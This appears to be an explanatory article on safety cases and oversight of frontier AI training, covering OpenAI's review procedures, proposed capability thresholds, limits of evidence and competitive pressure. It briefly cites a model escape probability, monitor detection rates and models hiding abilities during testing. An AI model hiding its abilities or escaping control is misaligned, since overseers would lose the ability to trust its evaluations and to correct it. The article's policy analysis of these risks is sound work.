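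California's law may not help either. The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI wrote for that law covers models it has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally, but training happens before deployment. If OpenAI ignored a veto during training, it would not clearly violate the framework, although it might face a claim that its public assurances were misleading, like the one in the attorney general's lawsuit.

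Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four independent assessors for a first phase of work inside the company. He calls the assessors credible partners but says the arrangement falls short of the 12 September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Inside OpenAI, the procedure amounts to prior approval, the strongest of the obligations set out at the start, but nobody outside the company can reject a safety case under the guidelines. OpenAI says it will publish its findings after investigating a serious incident. Under the guidelines, however, only internal bodies and auditors receive the safety cases, so the public may never see why OpenAI thought a run was safe.

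Google DeepMind uses a similar internal check at a later stage. Its February 2025 framework requires a company body to find the safety case adequate before the general release of a model that has reached a dangerous capability level. Anthropic's "strong argument" for the most serious risks remains mostly a recommendation to the industry.

### Agreed thresholds

OpenAI has also proposed a rule for the whole industry. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to humans. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each capability threshold.

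One proposed measure of progress is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely next words. Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to dispute. OpenAI would use it alongside other tests, which it will need because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

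The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal does not specify the threshold or what a developer must show to pass, so one company could accept a 90% detection rate for dangerous behaviour while another demanded 99.9%. Both could say they had met the standard, even though the first company would miss 100 times as many incidents.

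Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future* as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This fairly describes the current text, since a limit without a number cannot stop anyone. But the proposal puts the burden of justification on the developer, and companies could agree on the numbers later. They would also need to agree on who judges whether a developer has passed.

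### Evidence that may not exist

Safety cases for frontier AI may require evidence that nobody can produce. In the example, the developer claimed that the chance of an escape was at most 1 in 1,000. To support that figure with 95% confidence by testing alone, it would need about 3,000 comparable runs without an escape. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with the objective of keeping the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million. Supporting that figure in the same way would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. Developers therefore have to rely on arguments about how the system works, but they understand frontier models much less well than engineers understand reactors.

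Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Collman, Rogero and Brewer add in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that a test shows only the least a model can do. Users may later find ways to get it to do more, and a model may hide an ability during testing. They also object that companies guard against the dangers they can list and treat the rest as negligible. They want developers to assume they have missed something important and to quantify that risk too.

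Buhl and colleagues accept much of this. They wrote in 2024 that the methods were at an early stage and that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of much more dangerous systems. Their sketch of a safety case for a current model relies on the model being too weak to cause a catastrophe, an argument that will no longer hold as models improve. The case also expires if further training uses more than 10% of the computing power of the original training, and the developer must then write a new one.

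In principle, a developer that cannot show a training run is safe should stop it, so missing evidence is not an objection to safety cases. But reviewers may not enforce such a demanding rule. If every honest case fails, a company that wants to keep training will be tempted to accept weaker ones.

### Looking for confirmation

A team that must argue that its training run is safe may collect evidence that supports its argument and neglect the rest. Feakins and colleagues discuss a criticism by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Safety engineers similarly worry about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise for approving whatever the company already planned.

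Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case should organise the collection of evidence from the start of development until the system is retired. They criticise the AI safety field for focusing on the decision to release a model. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, not just because the aircraft didn't crash in testing. Starting the case early lets a team change the design when it finds a problem, instead of mostly defending a finished product just before launch.

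OpenAI's guidelines partly meet this objection by requiring a case before training continues. But reinforcement learning usually follows a long earlier stage of training, so the developer has already chosen the model's basic design by then. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a new design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read, and they want managers to weigh that risk before anyone builds the model. A case written at the reinforcement learning stage could recommend abandoning such a model, but the company would already have spent a great deal on it.

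No test of whether safety cases prevent accidents has been as rigorous as the tests of written justifications for antibiotics. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly consider them effective. It would be hard to measure what safety cases contribute, because accidents are rare in the industries that use them, and those industries also have inspectors, engineering standards and long experience.

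### Competitors and weak cases

Collman and colleagues expect competition to corrupt the process. An honest estimate of the total risk might frighten investors and prompt regulation, so companies have a strong incentive not to produce one. A company's own reviewers face the same pressure, particularly if a rival has just released a better model.

OpenAI's pauses in August and September are evidence that a developer will sometimes give up time for safety. However, the August pause followed a damaging and public failure, and OpenAI decided for itself when to stop. A company would find it harder to accept a reviewer's veto if nothing had gone wrong and a competitor was about to move ahead. Common thresholds could make the veto easier to accept, because each company would know that its rivals had to pass the same check. This would work only if someone could stop a company that approved its own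 training run on a weak safety case.

Buhl and colleagues recommend independent review and suggest that governments consider using safety cases to judge whether developers comply with future regulation. OpenAI has accepted part of this argument. Its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules", and called for mandatory national requirements with independent assessment. He also wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

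Some insiders doubt that the companies' problem is a missing requirement. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and blamed the company's culture of sprinting from one launch to the next, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026). He wants AI laboratories to run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). A hurried team could certainly treat a safety case as one more form to complete before the next launch. But a British nuclear operator does not rely on its culture alone, because it must also convince an outside inspector who can reject its safety case.
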